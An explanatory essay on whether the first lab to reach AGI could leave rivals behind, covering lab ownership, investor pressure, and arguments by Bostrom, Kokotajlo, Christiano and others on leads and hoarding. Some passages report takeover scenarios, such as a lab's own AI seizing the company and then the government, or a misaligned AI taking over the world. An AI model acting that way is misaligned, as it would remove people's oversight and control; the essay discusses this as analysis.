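# Would the first lab to build AGI put itself beyond its rivals' reach, and what would that mean for safety?

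## What a lead is, and who is in the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, most in the United States and China, are trying to build it. They compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips, and one of them may well build AGI some time before the others.

Suppose one of these companies trains a model and finds that it does the daily work of the company's research staff as well as they do. Nobody outside the company knows yet. The company could sell access to the model, as it did with earlier ones, or publish the model or its methods for anyone to use. It could keep quiet and put thousands of copies to work on the next model. Or it could slow down and use the time to find out how far it can trust the model. It would probably combine these options, perhaps by selling a weakened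 version while its own researchers use the full one. The decision could determine whether any rival ever catches up and how much care goes into building the most powerful systems.

Some companies say they have come part of the way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. In the same month OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Both companies assessed their own progress, and leading a quarter of the work under supervision is still some distance from the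 scene above.

### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and the one given here is demanding. A system that wrote superb software but could not plan a clinical trial or negotiate a merger would not qualify. The definition has mattered in practice because, for years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its early backer, made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Two forecasters whose dates for AGI are a decade apart may also have different systems in mind.

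Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Companies disagree about how much help counts. On the loosest definition, it has gone on for years, since researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the computer scientist John Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and adds, "We are not there yet." Much of the public disagreement over whether self-improvement has begun comes from people using these two different definitions.

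People also disagree about how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's figures, reported by Fortune (2026), show that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges and that engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But code is an input to research, and eight times the code could mean far less than eight times the progress. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who thinks the big companies have boarded a "hype train".

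The takeoff period is the time from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Its beginning may be hard to spot, even for the lab building the AI. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic told investors in the autumn of 2026 that future models may soon cross its internal threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress. It had not found that any current model had crossed it. It also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice an acceleration and might be slow again.

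A lead is the calendar time the second-placed lab would need to reach what the first has now. During takeoff, that time depends heavily on how soon the second lab can automate its own research. Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B and both move at the same pace. Lab A then automates its research and moves five times as fast for half a year. It makes thirty months of ordinary progress in that time while B makes six, so B would now need thirty months to catch up at its old pace, and A's lead has grown fivefold. But if B acquires the same automation immediately afterwards, it can cover that ground in six months, and A's lead hasn't grown at all.

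Outsiders can compare only the models they can access. Internal deployment, where a company uses a model itself before or instead of releasing it, therefore hides part of any lead.

Hoarding means keeping discoveries or models inside the lab rather than selling or publishing them. A lab would be hoarding if it found a way to halve the cost of training and told no one, or if it reserved its best model for its own staff. All companies have trade secrets, so hoarding is a matter of degree. It hinders fast followers, which are rivals that catch up cheaply by copying, buying or learning from the leader's results. A follower can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. This can pass on some of the leader's abilities at low cost. Distillation requires access to those outputs, so a leader that sells nothing gives its rivals much less to learn from.

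Finally, a decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages large enough to enable a lab or state to dominate the world completely, whether or not it chooses to. That is a very high standard. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not come to rule the world.

### What "beyond reach" can mean

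People who say the first lab to build AGI would leave its competitors behind can mean quite different things, and an argument that supports one of these claims often doesn't support another.

The mildest claim is that the first lab would gain a lasting commercial lead. A company can keep most of a market's customers and profits for decades while its rivals offer something nearly as good, as Google has in web search, so a lab could hold such a lead even if its rivals' models were just as capable. So far, AI customers seem less likely to stay with one company. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.96 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Fast as that is, it was a slowdown for Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes to a period when its models compared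 less well with OpenAI's. If he is right, customers still switch when the relative quality of the models changes.

A stronger claim is that rivals could not catch up in research. The leader's models would build their successors before any rival had matched the existing ones, and the gap would grow every month. A lab in that position might sell nothing, provided it could still pay for chips and electricity, and the public might not learn how far ahead it was.

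The strongest claim is that the lab, or whoever controlled it, could impose its will on competitors and governments, which is the decisive strategic advantage mentioned earlier. A research lead might produce that advantage, for instance through weapons or cyberattacks that nobody else could counter, but this needs a separate argument, because a company two years ahead of every rival would still have offices that police can enter and data centres that depend on somebody else's power grid.

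### The companies and who controls them

Who would make the choice, and who could overrule them, depends on ownership, and ownership changed a good deal in 2026.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on a safe path. KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) describes the two companies as closely matched since Claude came out in 2023. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The IPO and a private placement together raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

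Those who bought the shares gained little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board, though on Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical column, concludes that public shareholders have no voice. They do have votes, but too few to outvote the founders.

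OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial arm with a ceiling on investors' profits, and any excess was to go to the nonprofit. The ceiling was in effect a provision for winning the race, because it would apply only if OpenAI made enormous profits. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the ceiling, turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and gave the nonprofit a 26% stake, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft kept a stake that has since shrunk. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, and at the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in equity and share rights, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If OpenAI pulled far ahead of its rivals, its investors' profits would no longer be capped.

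xAI, which makes the Grok models, no longer stands alone. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and went public in June. Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026) puts Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at about 82%; Hindustan Times' *Tesla-SpaceX merger*, relying on Reuters, says about 85%. Either figure leaves the decision to one man. In the autumn, committees of independent directors at SpaceX and Tesla, his car company, were studying a merger that would create a business worth around $3.5 trillion, and in late November the talks were still going on.

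Google and Meta fund their AI work largely from advertising. Both have long been listed, but their founders hold special shares that let them outvote all other shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have this control at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg has it at Meta. Among the main Chinese developers, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is a listed e-commerce giant, and Moonshot AI and Zhipu started as specialist AI companies. These companies have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of many of their strongest models, so anyone with the hardware can run them.

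Some companies in the race have a financial interest in their rivals. *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%, though in non-voting shares. Microsoft earned about $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in a single quarter of 2026, and was also due to take part in Anthropic's private placement. If Anthropic pulled ahead of everyone else, Alphabet would gain from its shares even as its own AI business lost ground.

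### What investors expect

The listing price valued Anthropic at more than eighteen times its annualized October revenue of $81 billion. Investors would not pay that much for the present business alone. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a bet on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to get there. He is a commentator with strong opinions about AI risk, but if his reading is fair, Anthropic told buyers that they were paying for this bet.

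Expected valuations have fallen a little. Some investors had thought Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion but closed the first part of its autumn round at $1.25 trillion, raising $11 billion of the $30 billion it had hoped for, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). OpenAI needs the money, since it will reportedly burn through about $45 billion in 2026. It plans to triple its revenue to $105 billion in 2027. These figures come from The Information, as cited in *OpenAI verbrennt 45 Milliarden Dollar* (2026), and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

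Few investors in these labs could win a vote, so they exert pressure mainly through the price of new capital. A lab that stopped selling, or slowed down, would have to explain itself to the investors funding its next data centre. In Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a former US Treasury official describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but none will do it alone for fear that the others would take advantage.

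### Four views and where they part

Four views of the first lab's position run through the debate:

- The first lab would pull away and stay ahead, because its models would speed up its research while rivals worked at the old pace.
- Rivals would stay close, because ideas leak, staff change employers, and copying costs less than discovery.
- A careful lab should get ahead and then spend its lead, using the time in hand to slow down and do safety work before the others catch up.
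- No single lab should hold such a lead, and a common rule, a limit on the speed of development that binds every lab at once, would be safer than trusting the winner.

These can overlap. Someone may expect that the first lab to build AGI would increase its lead over its rivals, and for that reason want to prevent any lab from building it alone.

Much of the disagreement is over five questions that evidence can at least partly answer. How long do leads last, and would automated research lengthen them? What do labs that are ahead do to their rivals? Does competition make companies less cautious, or do those that fear an accident stay careful anyway? Do labs slow down when a rival is close behind, as the pauses of 2026 might suggest? What could a state do to a company that had moved ahead of all the others?

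## The view that the first lab would pull away and stay ahead

This view combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that the first lab to build AGI could get so far ahead that no rival would catch it. The other is that the people running the lab would try to get that far ahead. Most of the theory is about what a lab could do, and one of the main theorists doubts that people in such a position would go as far as they could.

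### Bostrom's frontrunner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how long AI takes to go from about human level to far above it, and how much time separates the runner-up from the leader. If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will be going through it at once, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. If it takes a length of time in between, either outcome is possible.

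To estimate the gap between leader and runner-up, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to acquire.

| Technology | First, on Bostrom's count | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
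| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

All six were state projects with military or symbolic value, and in many the follower had help from spies and published research, so the gaps are only a rough guide to how far one company might trail another. But most of them are much longer than the fast takeoff Bostrom describes. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in three weeks, even a four-month lead would be more than enough for the first lab to pull away.

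A lab can also pull away with a lead shorter than the takeoff, as Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, her reading-group guide to the chapter. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover point, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes in month twelve, the runner-up is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. The lead is six months throughout, but the gap in capability grows from a fairly small one early in the takeoff to the gap between a superintelligence and a system that still depends on human engineers.

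Copying the leader normally helps followers keep up, but Bostrom thinks this can stop working once the gap gets large, much as a cyclist who drops too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. The follower may no longer understand the leader's discoveries, or may lack the equipment to use them. A project run by AI could also keep its secrets better than one run by people, provided that its models are loyal, because copies of a model don't take bribes or leave for a better offer. A lab that had replaced most of its researchers with models would have far fewer people who could take its methods to a competitor.

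In a reply included in Grace's guide, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread, because an invention is worth more the more widely its owner can deploy it, and because a small group working alone is slower than everyone else put together. He estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Labs are much bigger now, but by the same measure, a company spending $80 billion a year, about what Anthropic was taking in by October 2026, would still need a 125-fold increase. Anyone who thinks a lab could pull away has to explain where such a large increase would come from or why the lab could do without it.

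### Kokotajlo's thirty years

Christiano expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, accepts that forecast in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argues that there is still at least a 30% chance that a single project will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

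He starts from history, claiming that at several points in the last 300 years the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could shoot down planes built thirty years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. No country ever had a thirty-year lead over all the others, because several industrial powers stayed close in technology and kept one another in check.

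The thirty years should shrink in proportion to the speed of progress. If everything moves ten times faster, a lead of three years should confer the same advantage. If everything moves a hundred times faster, less than four months should be enough. Leads of that length are common. Kokotajlo thinks a year is normal between the first and second projects in technology, especially among the rare projects with massive funding. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb, even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project.

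Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian, and the thirty-year figure is open to challenge. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, points out in an essay that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was more powerful than its opponents by every measure. Nearly all of Kokotajlo's examples are about winning battles, but Bostrom's definition requires complete domination, and running a country is much harder than defeating an army with older technology.

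The lead also has to last through the takeoff, and here Kokotajlo answers the objection that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He imagines labs that discover ideas and either publish or hoard them. Each lab can use everything public plus its own secrets. Suppose two labs can both draw on 1,000 public ideas, while A has 100 secret ones and B has 50, and each lab finds one new idea a year for every ten it can use. A finds 110 and B finds 105. If both keep everything they find, A's advantage grows from 50 ideas to 55. The other labs in the world may hold far more secrets than A between them, but no single lab can use them all, so A can lead without being more inventive than everyone else together. (Kokotajlo later withdrew his main conclusion from this model, because a lead that grows in ideas needn't grow in calendar time.)

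A lab that kept its technology to itself could still lose its lead through theft or a need for money. Kokotajlo doubts that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research does, since people would still work in ordinary companies with roughly the same internet. Suppose a rival needs two years to place a spy in a lab. At today's pace the spy arrives in time to take something useful, but if a decade of ordinary progress fits into one year, the spy arrives after the important part is over. Kokotajlo expected investors or a parent company to fund a lab for about five years, and pointed to DeepMind, which was then losing about $1 billion a year at Google's expense. He also asks why no country came to dominate by hoarding its technology during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried, banning exports of its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out both blueprints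 and expertise, which is much harder to prevent across a whole economy than in one company.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies go quiet early in the takeoff and rely on large investments or governments for money. They keep using public research while hoarding their own. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut this to six months. By then, Kokotajlo says, six months equal 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and they would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least sixty times faster than in that era. His argument is strongest at the fast end of the range, where it is fairly close to Bostrom's.

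What could keep the lead from shrinking? In his own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is his abbreviation for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo lists four forces that lengthen one:

- Hoarding lets the leader use discoveries that nobody else has.
- Large companies often slow their competitors down, for instance by lobbying for rules that make it harder to enter the market.
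- A lab that everyone knows to be ahead finds it easier to attract talent and investment.
- More users may bring more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users.

He calls the question of whether a lead would last "messy", and the four forces are harder to combine than the list suggests. A lab that sells nothing gets no feedback from users, and a lab that hides how good its models are can't use them to impress recruits. It could get some of both benefits by selling a weaker model, or by restricting the strongest one to chosen customers, as labs have begun to do. But any sale gives rivals some outputs to learn from.

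Kokotajlo's historical cases concern countries, whereas a company is smaller and has no army or territory. According to his review, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but not that a corporation could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company gaining control of the US government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", rather than going to war with it. Usually, the company's own AI would have taken over the company first. He had made a similar point in the comments on Grace's guide, about the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Other commenters objected that the Spaniards had help from smallpox and from large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo thought this made the comparison better, since an AGI could also win by backing one human faction against another.

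### Why a lab would want to stay ahead

A lab's ability to pull away matters less if no lab wants to use it. The labs' leaders have several reasons to want to pull away, and these don't all justify the same behaviour.

Profit is the most ordinary motive. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that its mission had always been his first priority. In a mocking account of the trial, Local News Matters contrasted this with his journal notes on how best to get a billion dollars for himself. Wanting to get rich gives a lab good reason to want the best model, but doesn't obviously favour hoarding it. Suppose a data centre can either earn $10 billion a year by serving customers or run models that do research. An owner interested only in money would turn the customers away only if the research promised to bring in more than $10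 billion. At present, sales pay for the research. Once the model is as good as the lab's own staff, research might become the more profitable use. Grace expects the better option to be obvious when the time comes, and says that whoever invented writing would probably have been wrong to keep it to themselves and seek power alone, even if that had looked tempting.

Fear of somebody else winning may be a stronger motive, because it also moves people who don't want power for themselves. OpenAI was founded partly out of this fear. Its founders worried that a single technology giant would monopolise the most powerful AI, and they presented OpenAI as an alternative to Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* describes almost everyone involved in OpenAI as obsessed with Demis Hassabis,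 who runs DeepMind, because they thought he might end up in sole control.

Less than two years after founding OpenAI, its founders had the same fear about one of their own, Musk. Over six weeks in August and September 2017, Musk, Brockman, Sam Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, argued about how to structure the company. Axios reports that OpenAI executives worried Musk "could become a dictator". On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk, under the subject line "honest thoughts", about what it would take to stop him from having control over any AGI they created. Sutskever also described his own failings and those of Altman and Brockman. Musk answered that he'd had enough, and he left OpenAI the following year.

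The three-week trial added testimony about these events but no ruling on who had been right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors, whose role was only advisory, took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust failed too. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had wanted a for-profit company he could control, and that the other founders had refused to give control to any one person, especially him. She was arguing her client's case, though the emails of 2017 fit her account reasonably well. Musk testified that AGI must be developed safely. Local News Matters reports that at a staff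 meeting he once called a young safety researcher, who had warned him that a race for AGI could be unsafe, a "jackass".

The founders knew each other well and agreed that it would be dangerous for one person to control AGI, but they couldn't agree on whom to trust with it. This is good evidence that fear drives labs to compete, and much weaker evidence of what any of the founders would have done with a decisive lead. The same fear later helped to produce Anthropic. Someone with this fear can want to be first and still sincerely dislike the race.

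Labs also face pressure from investors, whose money they need to stay in front. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. By 2018 he was writing in an email that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough", according to an Associated Press report carried by the radio station AM 870 The Answer (2026). Investors now provide tens of billions of dollars a year, at prices that make sense only if the lab stays at the front. They might still object to secrecy. Kokotajlo's quiet period requires backers who will wait years without seeing sales. A listed company that reports its revenue every quarter would struggle to arrange that unless its shareholders believed the hidden work was worth more than the lost business.

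Some people believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will shape the future. Mateusz describes this as a motive separate from profit that became prominent only in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states get it first. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes a coalition of democracies with "robust military superiority" that would share the benefits of AI more widely in exchange for support.

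Both men were writing about countries. The belief applies easily to companies too, since someone who thinks the winner's values will prevail has reason to care which company wins. But people can hold it without examining its assumptions. Mateusz separates four: that AI could give such an advantage, that one side could get it soon enough to justify the investment, that it would be good for that side to have it, and that trying would still be the best course after rivals had reacted. He writes about the United States and China, but a lab's leaders would have to establish the same four things. The last looks hardest for a company, because its own government might also react.

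### From ability to intention

Bostrom gives several reasons why a group with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to suppress its competitors. People usually value each further gain less than the one before, so someone with a fortune won't stake all of it on an even chance of doubling it, and a state won't risk its whole territory for a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. Many people also refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or stop once they have enough. They are also often unsure what would follow, and given the history of revolutions, they have reason to be.

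Conspirators must also worry about each other. Bostrom imagines a hundred people in a position to seize power. If sixty of them can shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each of the hundred therefore has some reason to defend the existing rules. That incentive would protect the public best in a lab where many people had to cooperate. It would offer less protection where one person held most of the votes, as Musk does at SpaceX, and less still if models did the work of staff who might have refused to take part.

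The last restraint is the consequences of exploiting a lead, and its best-known test is the American nuclear monopoly. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. Instead, the United States offered in 1946 to give up its monopoly and place nuclear technology under an international agency, a proposal known as the Baruch Plan. Stalin rejected it because he expected the other members to outvote him. One contributor to the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that the United States held back because it would have been politically unacceptable to kill millions of people when nobody could call it self-defence.

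If that guess is right, we can learn rather little from the monopoly about what a lab would do if it could stop its rivals far more easily and with less harm. Bostrom asks what a country would do if it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. The moral and political objections to nuclear war mostly wouldn't apply. A lab that could quietly disable its rivals' training runs would face a similar temptation, and its leaders could tell themselves that they were protecting the world from a less careful competitor.

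Kokotajlo says he doesn't expect a human group to take over the world. He thinks a project whose AI did what its makers wanted might choose not to, even if it could, and might instead use its power to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

A lab could gain a research lead that no rival can close without anyone wanting domination. It would only have to use its best model to help develop the next one and keep the results to itself, and profit or fear of a rival would be reason enough to do that. Its leaders could reach the position Bostrom describes through a series of ordinary business decisions, and only then have to decide what to do with it.

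The people running the leading project might not be the ones who decide whether to use its lead to take over. Most of Bostrom's reasons why a project might hold back depend on how people and human organisations behave, and he warns that an AI might have none of those reasons. An AI could value every further gain as much as the last, and it would have no fellow conspirators to fear. Kokotajlo thinks that an AI in the leading project might take over the world if it didn't share its makers' aims, though he doesn't expect the makers to try.

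## The view that rivals would stay close

People who expect rivals to stay close think that when the first lab built AGI, the runner-up would have something nearly as good, and could close the remaining gap for much less than the leader had spent opening it. The case for a runaway leader depends on rivals being unable to match the first AGI for months or years.

### Why the runner-up would have something nearly as good

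Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. With many groups trying to build AGI, one of them will therefore build a slightly worse version first. That version would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as AGI would. So whoever finally builds AGI will face competitors that already use systems almost as good.

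Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but it would be slow only compared with one that took days. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times today's rate. He thinks this holds even if AI systems can improve themselves, because the slightly worse systems would do so too, only more slowly.

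Nuclear weapons and human evolution both count against Christiano's view. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. Human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet only humans do science. If a slightly worse AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the first real AGI would have no serious competition. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas companies train every model to be as useful as possible. That is a good answer for coding and office work, which companies train for directly, but it is weaker if the most important ability is one that nobody knows how to train for. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that Christiano still thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

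### Why a company is worse placed than a country

Even a large technical lead might not help a company much. Christiano accepts that a major power could use such a lead to win a war, but a company starts much smaller. He argues that a company would have to account for a large share of the world's spending to own more computing power than everyone else combined, and that at that size it would be more like a coalition of states than a project. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at about $410 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026 was about a fifth of that.

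The thirty-year lead that Kokotajlo thought decisive was also a lead between whole countries. A lab with that lead would be more like a single present-day company sent back to the 1990s. Its software would be far ahead of everyone else's, but it would depend on the power stations, chip factories and courts of the time. Critics made the same objection to his example of Germany in 1939 attacking the world of 1910, which they said couldn't have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep the German tanks moving. He replied that Germany would have captured western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed, but later accepted that the critics might be right.

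### Kokotajlo's mistake

One of the best arguments for this view comes from Kokotajlo, who had argued against it. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas (the number of discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks) with a lead in time. He had shown that a lead in ideas tends to grow, and assumed that the lead in time would grow with it.

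Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds 100 ideas a year, it is one year behind. If AI then speeds up research so that the rival finds 1,000 ideas a year, the rival would need only about five weeks to find the same 100. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

Whether the first lab to build AGI could put itself beyond its rivals' reach depends on how much progress the labs share. Kokotajlo first imagines that no lab shares what it discovers. He compares the labs to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

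The same thing happens in his model of ideas when the leader's advantage grows from 50 ideas to 55 in a year. At first the rival finds 105 ideas a year, so it needs a little under six months to make up the 50. A year later it finds about 115, so making up the 55 takes just as long. As long as this continues, the lead in ideas keeps growing while the lead in time stays the same.

Now suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. In the comparison with the cars, nine-tenths of the acceleration now comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. Both go much faster, but the distance between them grows only slightly, so the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. Kokotajlo concludes that holding a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

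This doesn't make the leader worse off, because at ten times the old speed, five weeks bring as many new ideas as a year used to. But the leader hasn't gained much either. Kokotajlo had argued that a one-year lead could become decisive once progress ran thirty times as fast, because it would then contain thirty years' worth of ideas at the old speed. If most progress is shared, the leader would still be only a little more than one year's worth of ideas ahead.

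He withdrew the argument but not all of its conclusion. He still thinks a single company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The disagreement is then largely about how much of a leading lab's progress comes from outside the lab. That share falls when labs publish less, and it could fall much further once a lab's own models do most of its research.

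### Using the leader's model to catch up

The economist Parker Whitfill points out that recursive self-improvement, which is usually expected to help the leader, could help a follower too. Suppose a lab trains a model that builds a better second model, the second builds a better third, and the lab then sells access to the third. A rival could use it to build a fourth. If each step cost $10 billion, the rival would have saved $20 billion by skipping the second and third models. If its staff and chips were as good as the leader's, it would be behind only by the length of time the leader had used the third model privately before releasing it.

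Whitfill's follower uses the leader's model as a researcher rather than relying on distillation. The leader could forbid customers to use the model to build competitors, but Whitfill asks how it could enforce the ban, legally or technically. Much AI research is ordinary programming and data analysis, which are among the main things customers pay for. The leader might do better to sell only a weaker model or, if research needs a lot of computing power, to limit how much any outsider can run the stronger one.

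The follower also needs its own data centres. One reader of Kokotajlo's article compared the race to the age of battleships, when a better design gave a country only a brief advantage because every country with enough shipyards switched to the new type and the race began again. If AI is similar, a lab that is short of ideas could catch up only if it had enough chips. A follower might also run out of time. During the Industrial Revolution, followers had decades to make sense of a stolen blueprint, but in a fast takeoff a lab might have a few months to learn to use the leader's code as well as the leader does.

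### What hoarding costs

A leader can deny its rivals much of this help by keeping its models to itself, but it would lose the sales that pay for its computing power. Christiano argues that companies let others use their inventions because they get paid for it, and then spend the money on inventing more. A company that refuses to sell its inventions has less to spend than competitors that sell theirs, so it ends up with fewer chips.

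The losses that Kokotajlo expected a backer to cover were far smaller than today's. DeepMind's were about $1 billion a year. OpenAI's reported cash burn in 2026 is about $45 billion, even after sales of about $35 billion, a figure inferred from its plan to triple them. Without those sales it would have to find up to $80 billion a year, depending on how much it saved by not serving customers, and the first part of its autumn funding round raised only $11 billion. Anthropic is in a better position, because the $119.5 billion from its share sale and private placement would replace its revenue, at October's rate, for a little under eighteen months.

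Faster progress could make hoarding even harder. If AI makes the economy boom, companies that sell AI will grow with it. An investor who can afford to fund the leading lab one year may be far too small to do so three years later. Kokotajlo accepted this in discussion, and agreed that a hoarding lab could know more than anyone else and still lose its lead as its funding fell behind. The one solution he saw was for a government to tax the booming economy to fund a secret project.

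### Telling a head start from a lasting advantage

Selling helps a lab's rivals, but the revenue also helps fund the lab's efforts to stay ahead of them. Sytsma offers a way to work out which effect is stronger. He distinguishes a first-mover advantage, a head start that lasts for a limited time, from a "decisive economic advantage", a lead that keeps widening by itself until the follower can do little to close it. His model describes two competing economies rather than two companies, and tracks the gaps between them in technology quality, how widely they use AI, and hardware.

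When hardware is plentiful, four numbers determine whether the follower catches up. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which the technology gap would close by itself as ideas spread, and *d* the rate at which the gap in use would close. Let *b* measure how much wider use improves the technology, for instance by producing data to learn from, and *c* how much better technology leads to wider use. As long as *a* and *d* are positive, the follower catches up if

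*a* × *d* > *b* × *c*

In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, which would halve them in about three and a half years, but *b* and *c* are both 0.9. The left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.81, so the leader pulls away even though ideas spread quickly. In another example, progress has stalled. The gaps close at 0.25 a year, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1, so the left side is about twelve times the right, and the follower catches up.

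The leader can also pull away if its models improve their successors faster than ideas reach the follower. The technology gap then reinforces itself, and *a* is negative. A chip shortage holds the leader back at first, but it ends up holding back the follower instead if the leader spends enough of its extra income on new capacity and learns enough from using it.

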